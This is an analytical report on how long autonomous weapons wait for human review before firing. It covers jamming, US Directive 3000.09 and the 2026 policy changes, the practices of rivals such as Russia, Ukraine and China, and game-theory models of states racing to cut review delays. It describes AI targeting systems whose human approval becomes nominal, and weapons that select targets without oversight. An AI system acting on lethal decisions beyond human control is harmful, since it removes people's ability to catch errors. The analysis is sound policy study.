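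Supply is also a serious limit. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million, a Shahed as little as $35,000 and an interceptor drone $3,000 to $5,000. A Patriot battery that fires instantly at every Shahed will soon run out of missiles. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a white paper urging the US to adopt these drones, prioritizes pilot training, early warning and communications. It argues that AI aids may improve the drones later but cannot replace those basics.

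Operators who choose targets on the ground have a different workload. The Cipher Brief's piece on Ukraine reports that Avengers, an AI system that analyzes drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks when human validation becomes a fiction. Reviewing each asset for five seconds would take less than 17 hours a week, while a minute each would take 200 hours, or five people working 40 hours each. A headquarters could staff that if the targets arrived evenly, but they probably arrive in bursts, when the same people are busiest.

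Ukraine has reasons besides speed to want fewer people involved. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, and Ukrainian frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength. Autonomy that keeps operators alive, or lets one do the work of several, would be valuable even if it didn't speed up any decisions.

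### When the link is lost

If jamming cuts the link between the operator and the weapon, the operator can't approve or stop anything, however long or short the review is. ARI calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that depends on its operator may become useless when the signal fails. It adds that the risk of unintended engagements is also highest in this situation, since nobody can recall the weapon.

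Ukrainian forces have found several ways around jamming that still let a person choose the target. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt. Others navigate without satellite signals, and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that do this by recognizing landmarks. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link works, and the drone continues toward it if the link drops.

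Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise. This estimate measures the benefit of getting through interference, not of skipping human review. The CSIS paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's use of AI as partial, because it helps with tasks such as recognizing and tracking targets but does not make the whole system autonomous.

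A military still has to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre describes three settings for uncrewed vehicles:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a human has already authorized and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it follows the same limits on attack but may use limited lethal force in self-defense.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that no human has approved.

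A navy could choose any of these and still require a five-second review whenever the link works. Scharre also points out that links can work partially. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and bandwidth, but they may still let someone in a nearby vehicle approve targets.

The link between drone and pilot affects review in two ways. A drone that waits near a jammer for its pilot to decide gives the jammer more time to break the connection, so a long review can be cut off before it finishes. According to Steckler, some units also transmit lower-resolution images to avoid detection. The pilot may then be unable to identify the target, however long the review lasts.

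### Strikes planned over minutes or hours

Many attacks are not races. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that, except in self-defense, pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A five-second delay is less than 2 percent of the shorter wait and about 0.1 percent of the longer one. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment during an hour, adding five seconds loses about one engagement in 720.

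AI has made finding targets much faster. An official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told a journalist that image recognition in the Maven targeting system raised its output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The 5,000 figure is a claimed peak rather than an average, but the gap is so large that something other than finding targets must have limited the pace of the strikes.

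The same numbers give an estimate of how many reviewers a campaign would need. Spending ten minutes on each of 340 targets takes about 57 hours, or about seven people working one eight-hour shift each. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 would take more than 100 people. A commander who wants each strike reviewed properly can hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets, but the crew of a ship under missile attack can do neither.

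Commanders can also demand speed when the target does not require it. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, on decisions at machine speed, recounts reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate target lists in Gaza. According to those reports, operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to verify. That pressure came from the pace of the campaign. The piece calls this kind of review "the worst of both options" because it slows the attack without making it safer.

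A faster campaign does not necessarily achieve more. Steckler argues that AI helped the US strike Iran faster and on a larger scale but did not bring strategic success, and he compares the strike count to the counts of sorties and bombs that misled the US in Vietnam.

### Cyber defense

Cyber defenders race to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The second Cipher Brief piece cites the Zero Day Clock, which security researchers maintain to track the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour later in 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

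AI tools can now find a flaw, write a patch and send it to a person for approval. According to the piece, waiting for this review seemed prudent in 2020 but can now let a rival act first.

The numbers show that attackers are getting faster, but not that a few seconds of review would matter. Five seconds is 0.006 percent of a day and 0.14 percent of an hour. It would become noticeable only if attackers' time fell to the projected one minute, of which it is 8 percent. If human review now lets attackers get in first, the cause is probably that patches wait hours or days for someone to look at them. The piece doesn't measure how long review takes, or how much of the time goes to testing and installing the patch. An average across many flaws is also a poor guide to when an attacker will reach a particular network.

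A defender can usually reverse a bad patch. The piece similarly distinguishes between reversible and irreversible actions, and treats cyber as an easier case for autonomy than lethal weapons. Its figures may justify installing some patches automatically, but they are of very little use to a warship's captain deciding when to fire.

### How much tempo matters

The same piece argues more broadly that AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but a cycle with a human decision in it will still run at human speed. A rival that lets the machine decide could be orders of magnitude faster. Scharre (2018) quotes a similar warning from 2016 by Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, that others would not be as constrained and that the US would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not follow.

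In his 2016 report, Scharre argued that for many uses a human could stay in the loop "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay." Homing missiles already steer themselves, so the person only has to authorize the target. He made an exception for saturation attacks and accepted that an adversary's autonomous weapons could create more exceptions. Even then, he thought a human could remain on the loop as long as communications worked.

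Steckler gives another reason to doubt that removing human review would make a military fast. Human oversight is only one of eight barriers to military AI that he lists, along with technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing and integration. The Pentagon's Replicator program aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. An American company told Steckler that the catapults used to launch larger drones in Ukraine break after about 20 launches. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise calls the US problem institutional rather than technological. According to an article in War on the Rocks, competition depends on how broadly a military adopts a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first.

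Most of these barriers slow a military over months or years, and they help determine whether a navy has fast weapons and how many. But once both navies have them, more efficient procurement can't help a ship in a duel that lasts seconds. Steckler's evidence is therefore a strong reply to the idea that human review is what holds the US military back, but it does little to rebut the idea that review can cause the loss of a particular engagement.

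Automation could also make review a larger share of the time a strike takes. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* predicts that machines will make observing, orienting and acting much faster, while people continue to control the decision. Suppose that a strike now takes five minutes, including five seconds of final review. If automation cuts everything else to 15 seconds, the review goes from less than 2 percent of the total to a quarter of it. The review still takes five seconds, though, and the whole strike is 280 seconds faster. The review causes a force to lose the engagement only if the target escapes, or the enemy fires, in those five seconds.

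Steckler concedes to those who think tempo decides combat that human decisions are likely to be the tightest bottleneck for armed autonomous systems. The bottleneck he describes, however, is the whole process of getting permission under the rules of engagement, which took between five minutes and an hour in his examples. Shortening a five-minute clearance by one minute would save 12 times as much time as removing a five-second check at the end.

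Crews also have to trust a fast system to benefit from its speed. A defense official told Steckler that a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because of doubts about using it in combat, so the ship went without any speed the update might have offered.

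## What states have said and done about their own thresholds

Officials who want faster weapons often argue that rivals will not wait for human review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some US defense leaders think the country may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

To test the argument, it helps to separate what a government says its weapons may do, what its fielded weapons can do, and what its crews let them do in combat. The Switchblade 600, a US attack drone, shows how ability and use can differ. Just Security reports that earlier versions could keep chasing a chosen target after losing the radio link, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. A rival who judged the drone by its software alone would overestimate how much its crews delegated.

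### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose stated aims include making failures rarer and less harmful. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an online database of AI policies, quotes the central requirement. Designers must build weapons that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment.

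According to Just Security, "appropriate" has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the UN said the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. The judgment doesn't have to come just before the shot. A commander can exercise it by deciding to switch on a ship's defenses in a particular stretch of water, after which the system fires without waiting. A weapon can therefore comply without any review delay, and one that waits ten minutes could still fail to comply if trained operators can't understand its display.

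The directive does limit how long a weapon can search for targets. The weapon must finish its engagements within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get instructions from an operator. But this rule doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum time to review the targets.

A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. According to The Cipher Brief, the directive also permits supervised weapons that fire by themselves to defend bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks.

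Under the directive, a weapon can pick its own targets and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the "specific target group" it attacks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now find and attack them one by one. If they may, the brigade could say it had a human in the loop even though the last human decision was to launch the swarm and nobody reviewed the choice of individual tanks.

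Pentagon officials describe the policy more simply. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one cited the directive and said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." Yet the directive permits weapons that need only a supervisor, and Aegis and Patriot have modes that fire without a person approving each shot. The official may not count each of those shots as a critical operational decision. Another told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets." That may refer only to newer AI software. According to Just Security, no report has described the US deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

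### The push to change US policy in 2026

In January 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" military. The phrase refers to how widely and quickly the military adopts AI, and such adoption would not necessarily shorten the delay for human review before a weapon fires.

A new contract policy that month also required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent US technology firm. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep fully autonomous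 use available. It does not show that the Pentagon planned to use Anthropic's models that way, or how long any weapon waits for human review.

On June 5, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by September 3. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), claims that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but offers no evidence. It also tells intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI and how other countries use and govern it. The agencies may already have classified evidence for the claim, but outsiders can't check it.

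The order requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule. Annual revisions would help the policy keep up with technology, but they would make its current wording a poor guide to what US weapons will do in a few years.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, December 2026) mentions no new version of the directive, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. It describes plans for a new command, announced by Hegseth on September 30, that should begin operating by October 2027. The command's mission, to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, is still an intention, and the mission statement doesn't mention human review.

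The targeting doctrine revised in April is more specific about the human's role. According to NDTV, it describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and future systems as ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring." That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is evidence of what military planners expect, not how they set today's weapons.

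Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include what adversaries are doing. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how it would stop rivals from manipulating autonomous weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians, and whether rivals might exploit such incidents to make the US lose access to allied territory. If he is right to worry about this, a rival could benefit from US weapons that fire too quickly, even without faster weapons of its own.

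The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment." According to NOTUS, the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

Written policy may also be a poor guide to practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, which encourage monitoring systems in real time. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

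Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, but the Pentagon may struggle to apply even these, because the division that helps teach them to staff had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. A delay threshold would need people to check that software and crews observe it.

### The United Kingdom and NATO

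Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 1, 2026) reported that UK defense officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," which is a prediction rather than a report of an adversary's weapon firing without review. It is unclear whether the government lifted the requirements.

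The UK could drop the requirement without changing its general principle. According to an article on The Cove, UK military policy since 2024 has called for "appropriate human oversight," which is as flexible as the US phrase. An officer who watches a system choose its own targets and can stop it is arguably overseeing it.

Semafor also reports that other NATO countries, which it doesn't name, are debating looser rules. Each member decides how its own forces use their weapons, so a British change wouldn't bind the rest. Allied ships defending the same convoy could then have different delay thresholds, leaving those with the shortest delays to do most of the firing in a fast attack.

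### China

At UN talks in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. On paper, this goes further than US policy, which prohibits neither. But China's narrow definition covered only weapons that, among other features, could not be stopped once started and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that fires without approval but has an abort button would not fit that definition, so China could support such a ban and still field weapons with no review delay.

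Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, Watson describes it as mainly an effort to build AI into command systems, information processing and planning. The aim is to understand a situation and act before the enemy can organize a response.

Much of that speed would come before anyone has to approve a shot. If software gives a commander a clear picture in one minute instead of ten, the commander can use some of the nine minutes saved to review the target, or strike nine minutes sooner. The writing Watson describes shows that Chinese strategists want to be fast, but it doesn't show which option a Chinese commander would choose. Her account also draws on American studies of Chinese military thought, so it is secondhand evidence about intentions.

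The Chinese army's structure is one reason to expect it to leave decisions to humans. The army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. A party that watches its officers this closely may not want a weapon to start a fight without permission. But this is an inference from how the party treats its officers, and there is little public evidence about how long Chinese weapons wait for human review.

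### Russia and Ukraine

Russia's V2U attack drone, deployed in February 2025, is the subject of the most direct public claim that a US rival has removed human review. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called the drone autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. If so, no one can review its choices once jamming cuts the radio link, whatever delay Russian rules might require.

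Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Russian weapons that sound alarming. It can also examine the wreckage of drones that come down on its territory, so its account of the hardware deserves some weight. But wreckage containing a computer that can choose targets doesn't show how often Russian crews rely on that computer, or what they tell it to look for.

Russia has said in UN talks that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide what form the control takes, so its position does not commit it to any particular delay for human review.

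Ukraine's drones can also do more on their own after losing their radio link. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then adjust its path without a radio signal, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. People chose the type of target and the location, but the software could have made the final choice of which aircraft to hit.

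Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. The Cipher Brief says full autonomy is still rare and that most systems use autonomy to navigate or finish an attack rather than to choose targets. Both can be right, since Semafor describes what some drones can do, not how most of them operate.

Ukraine's government openly wants more autonomy in its weapons. Defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said the country needs to get drone operators off the battlefield. The near-term plan is to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and the eventual goal is full autonomy. In late 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while their operators stayed in safe locations. Remote control can therefore keep operators out of danger while they still make the decisions,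 as long as the communications link holds.

Ukraine doesn't have a single threshold. How long it waits before firing depends on the weapon and the target. Its Octopus interceptors can attack without human approval, while people still judge the targets that Avengers finds.

### Whether authoritarian states delegate more

Those who expect authoritarian rivals to delegate more readily can point to weaker restraints at home. A government that faces no free press, independent courts or opposition suffers less politically when its weapons kill the wrong people. It may also trust software more than its own officers, since software cannot defect or join a coup. There is little public evidence for this view. Neither the White House memorandum nor the British official's remark includes an example. The V2U is an example if the reports are accurate, but it is one weapon, and the reports rely heavily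 on Ukrainian sources.

The same distrust could lead a ruler to delegate less. A ruler who fears losing control may want every important decision to go up the chain of command, and a weapon that fires by itself could start a war the ruler did not choose. Party control of the Chinese army and Chinese strategists' interest in command systems both fit this view, but neither shows that any Chinese weapon needs approval before it fires.

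The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because controlling the rules is different from reviewing each shot. A headquarters could keep very tight central control by dictating where a weapon may fire and at what, and by forbidding local officers to change the settings, yet still let it fire without delay or human review. A party worried about accidental war might keep the decision to switch such weapons on for itself, especially in a crisis, and then let them run at full speed once fighting had started.

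The known cases of delegation don't divide neatly by type of government either. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. The US Captor torpedo, which launches itself, is older. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

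Democracies account for several of the best-documented examples, including Ukraine's Octopus, which makes it hard to claim that only authoritarian states let weapons fire without approval. The examples don't prove that democracies delegate more than authoritarian states, because democratic governments, companies and journalists also disclose more.

A state's circumstances seem to explain how much it delegates to machines better than its type of government does. Ukraine has delegated the most where it faces mass drone attacks and jamming, and it is severely short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that Fedorov put the number absent without leave at 200,000. Russia has far more manpower, so it has less need to replace people, but its drones also lose their links to operators.

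A navy trying to predict how a Chinese destroyer will behave should therefore ask what threats the ship's captain is preparing for. If they include dozens of missiles at once, or jamming that cuts off contact with headquarters, the ship probably has an automatic mode, much as US warships do. Party control may well matter more to whether the captain may use that mode in a tense peacetime encounter.

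### What governments keep secret

None of these governments is known to have published the review delay of a particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the directive's review process. The newest public US targeting doctrine dates from 2018, according to NDTV, and the April revision became known only because Bloomberg saw it. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to send its committees annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

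States have military reasons for the secrecy. An enemy who knew that a ship waited five seconds could plan an attack that left it only four. A published number might also mislead, because crews can change a system's mode as the threat changes. The most useful public information tends to come from people who have operated the weapons, such as the C-RAM operator Scharre relied on, but even that account gives no review time.

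## How a rival's shorter delay changes the best choice

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said at a Washington Post event that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also quote his caveat that the US might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete. Work said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*.

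Work did not say that the US should match such a competitor. Whether the US should do so depends partly on how much more harm waiting does when a rival is faster, which a military can estimate by treating the rival's behavior as fixed. It also depends on how the rival would respond if the US shortened its review delay, and predicting that requires a model in which both sides choose their delays.

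### The best delay against a given rival

A simple formula for the expected loss from one recommendation puts the benefit and the cost of waiting on the same scale:

*J*(*t*) = *qC*[*e*₀ + (1 − *e*₀)exp(−*t*/*T*)] + *kLt*

Here *t* is the review delay in seconds. The table explains the other symbols and gives each an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | 0.02 |
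| *C* | Cost of a wrong engagement | 100 |
| *e*₀ | Share of wrong recommendations that no amount of review would catch | 0.3 |
| *T* | Time in which review catches about 63 percent of the errors it can catch | 3 s |
| *k* | Added risk, for each second of waiting, that the enemy gets through | 0.01 |
| *L* | Loss if the enemy gets through | 10 |

The first part of the formula is the expected loss from wrong engagements. It is *qC*, or 2, with no delay and falls toward 0.6 as the delay grows, quickly at first and then slowly. The second part is the expected loss from waiting, which grows by *kL*, or 0.1, with each second of delay.

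The best delay is the point at which waiting a moment longer would save exactly as much as it costs. Waiting reduces the loss from wrong engagements at a rate of [*qC*(1 − *e*₀)/*T*]exp(−*t*/*T*) and adds to the other loss at a rate of *kL*. Setting the two rates equal and solving for *t* gives

*t*\* = *T* ln[*qC*(1 − *e*₀)/(*TkL*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, even the first moment of waiting costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

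A faster rival raises *k*. The table shows what happens when *k* rises and the other values stay the same.

| Risk per second, *k* | Best delay | Loss at the best delay | Loss if the delay stays at 4.6 s | Loss with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 s | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 s | 1.71 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 s | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.00 |

Suppose a rival stops waiting for human review, and this doubles *k* from 0.01 to 0.02. The best reply is to cut the delay from 4.6 seconds to 2.5. Firing at once, as the rival does, would be worse than keeping the 4.6-second delay, with a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.82. Each doubling of *k* takes about 2.1 seconds off the best delay until it reaches zero.

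The rival's delay enters the formula only through its effect on *k*, which is small if the rival's weapons take much longer to arrive than the review lasts.

A rival may also wait less because it has different values. In Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), Frank Kendall says he doesn't expect all adversaries to be as careful to avoid killing civilians, and that those who worry less can decide more quickly. In the formula, such a rival has a lower *C*. With *C* at 30 instead of 100, and everything else as in the first table, its best delay would be about one second. That doesn't make one second right for a country that gives more weight to avoiding civilian deaths.

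Army leaders objected to Kendall's remarks. Patrick Murphy, the Army's undersecretary, said that competitors didn't share American values but that the US would not compromise on them. Kendall and Murphy can both be right, because a faster rival can raise *k*, as Kendall fears, even if the US keeps *C* the same, as Murphy wants. The best delay then gets shorter even though the US cares about civilians as much as before.

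A military can also respond by making review faster. If a better display cut *T* from three seconds to one, the operator would catch as many errors in one second as they previously caught in three. At *k* = 0.05, the best delay would rise from zero to about one second, and the expected loss would fall from 2.00 to 1.61.

### How far to trust the formula

The exponential curve in the formula has some support from psychology. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* similarly describes people's success rate rising toward a limit as they get more time. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a related curve to visual judgments people made within 0.7 to 4.2 seconds, which is close to the range that matters here. But those people were not checking a machine's recommendation, so automation bias could not have affected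 them.

The real curve also seems to start flat. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* describes an initial period when people do no better than chance, then a steep rise, then a ceiling. The formula leaves out the initial period. In the formula, the first half second is the most useful, even though the operator may still be looking up at the screen.

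If the operator catches nothing in the first 1.5 seconds and the curve then follows the formula, the best delay at *k* = 0.01 becomes 6.1 seconds. At *k* = 0.02, the smallest loss from waiting is 2.01, at four seconds, which is slightly worse than firing at once. The best choice therefore jumps from about six seconds to zero as the rival gets faster. In either case, a one-second delay would be worse than none. A military that trimmed its delay a little at a time to keep up with a rival could end up with a wait that loses engagements but is too short to prevent mistakes.

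The formula also assumes that every second of waiting adds the same risk. This is a reasonable approximation, at least for short waits, when nobody knows exactly when the enemy will fire. It doesn't fit the duel in which ships A and B had weapons that hit almost instantly. Each ship in that duel does best by waiting slightly less than the other, so both could keep shortening their delays until neither waits at all.

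The values assigned to the two losses are also a weak point. Setting *C* at 100 and *L* at 10 makes a wrong engagement ten times as bad as an enemy getting through, a ratio that a captain with 300 sailors aboard might reject. If the two losses were equally bad, the best delay would be zero even at the lowest *k* in the table. A delay is worthwhile only if *C* is more than about twice *L*.

If automation bias led operators to accept almost every recommendation, raising *e*₀ from 0.3 to 0.9, the best delay would again be zero. A military with poorly trained operators has less reason to give them time for review, but it would do better to train them than to remove the delay.

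The formula leaves out several other things, including attackers that get through because an operator wrongly rejects a correct recommendation. Good public data on *q*, *e*₀ and *k* for real weapons are also lacking. The formula is therefore better for showing whether the best delay gets longer or shorter than for calculating it in seconds.

Even with good data, a fixed delay would not be the best rule, because an operator who is certain after two seconds gains nothing by waiting for five. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) shows that for many kinds of uncertain deadline, the best approach is to gather evidence until it reaches a required level, and to lower that level as time passes.

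### When the rival responds

A rival may answer a cut with a cut of its own. To see where this could lead, suppose two sides have the same values as before, except that each one's *k* depends on the other's delay, *r*:

*k* = 0.03exp(−*r*/6)

A rival that fires at once creates a risk of 0.03 per second, and a rival that waits longer creates less. With these risks, the best-delay formula gives a best reply of about 1.3 seconds plus half the rival's delay.

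Both sides start with a five-second review delay. A's best reply is 3.8 seconds, B's best reply to that is 3.2, and A then goes to 2.9. They settle at about 2.7 seconds each, a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own delay alone. Each side's expected loss is now 1.69, up from 1.52 when both waited five seconds, though both still allow some time for review.

If the risk from a rival that fires at once is instead 0.06 per second, the same series of replies brings the delay to zero on the third move. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to wait when the rival fires at once.

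This illustration leaves out the risk that a mistaken attack starts a war. Three standard two-player games show how beliefs about such accidents determine whether either side would want to cut its delay.

In each game, A and B choose whether to keep a five-second delay or cut it to zero. All the payoffs are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. Each side gets zero if both keep their delays. A side that cuts alone gains a military advantage worth 2, minus its losses from accidents. A side that keeps its delay while the other cuts loses 6. If both cut, the advantages cancel out and each side is left with only its losses from accidents. The games differ only in how much a side that cuts loses from accidents.

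Suppose first that accidents are rare or easy to contain. They cost 1 if one side cuts and 2 each if both do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **A cuts** | 1, −6 | −2, −2 |

A does better by cutting its delay whether or not B cuts. If B doesn't cut, A gets 1 instead of 0, and if B does, A gets −2 instead of −6. The same is true for B, so both cut, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Wesley and Poynton seem to have something like this in mind when they write in Small Wars Journal that "unilateral restraint is not arms control" and warn that adversaries may not accept limits the US adopts.

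Now suppose that even one side's unsupervised weapons would often hit airliners, fishing boats or friendly aircraft. Accidents cost 3 if one side cuts and 4 each if both do. This is a stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit:

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **A cuts** | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

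A does best to keep its delay if B keeps its own, and to cut it if B cuts. The situation is stable whether both sides keep their delays or both cut them, but both prefer the outcome in which they wait. Someone who thinks the Patriot shoot-downs were typical of fast weapons might see the choice this way.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a race to build artificial superintelligence is so dangerous that states would be better off cooperating. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt. The argument is harder to make for review delays. A wrong engagement can be terrible, but it is a much smaller danger than losing control of a superintelligence, so a military advantage could more easily outweigh it.

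In the last case, one fast force is fairly safe, because people on the slower side have time to recognize an error and hold their fire. Two fast forces could turn the same error into a war before anyone could stop them. Accidents cost 1 if one side cuts and 8 each if both do. This is chicken, named for the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses:

| | B keeps | B cuts |
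|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **A cuts** | 1, −6 | −8, −8 |

Here A should keep its delay if it expects B to cut, because it would lose 6 by keeping and 8 by cutting. In the two stable outcomes, one side cuts and the other keeps, and each side wants to be the one that cuts. Altmann and Sauer somewhat support the belief behind this game. They think interactions between two sides' autonomous weapons could escalate out of control, but that this would not happen against an opponent without such weapons.

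It is hard to say which game applies, because that depends on how often weapons would make mistakes in encounters that mostly haven't happened yet. Two governments could also disagree, with one thinking it is in a stag hunt while its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma and shortens its review delay.

People often describe autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but that framing can be a choice made in advance. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models handle strategic dilemmas. In one scenario, the defense minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or speed up their deployment. The minister's country gains a decisive edge in the air if it alone speeds up, and gets its worst outcome if it alone limits its drones. If both countries speed up, they face a constant risk of misfires and end up worse off than if both had limited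 their drones.

Those outcomes form a prisoner's dilemma, but a language model wrote the scenario to fit that game. If misfires outweighed the advantage in the air, the scenario would be a stag hunt instead. Cobben and colleagues' classification allows for this kind of ambiguity, since each strategic risk they classified fits an average of three of their six games.

Leaving out one of the four outcomes can also bias the choice. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo, which favored building, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did.

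Kendall's argument has a similar gap. He compared a US that waits with rivals that don't, but didn't consider the case in which both wait. He said he didn't think anyone could stop autonomy, so he might have replied that this case is impossible. But that would be a prediction about rivals' choices, which in a stag hunt depend partly on what they expect the US to do.

### How much confidence it takes to keep waiting

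In the stag hunt, a government should keep its delay only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its delay, the government's expected payoff is −6(1 − *p*) if it keeps its own delay and −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) if it cuts it. Keeping the delay is better when *p* is more than 2/3, or about 67 percent.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives the general rule *p* = *w*/(*w* + *b*), where *w* is how much a government saves by cutting its delay if its rival has cut, and *b* is how much it loses by cutting if its rival has not. In the table, *w* is 2 and *b* is 1.

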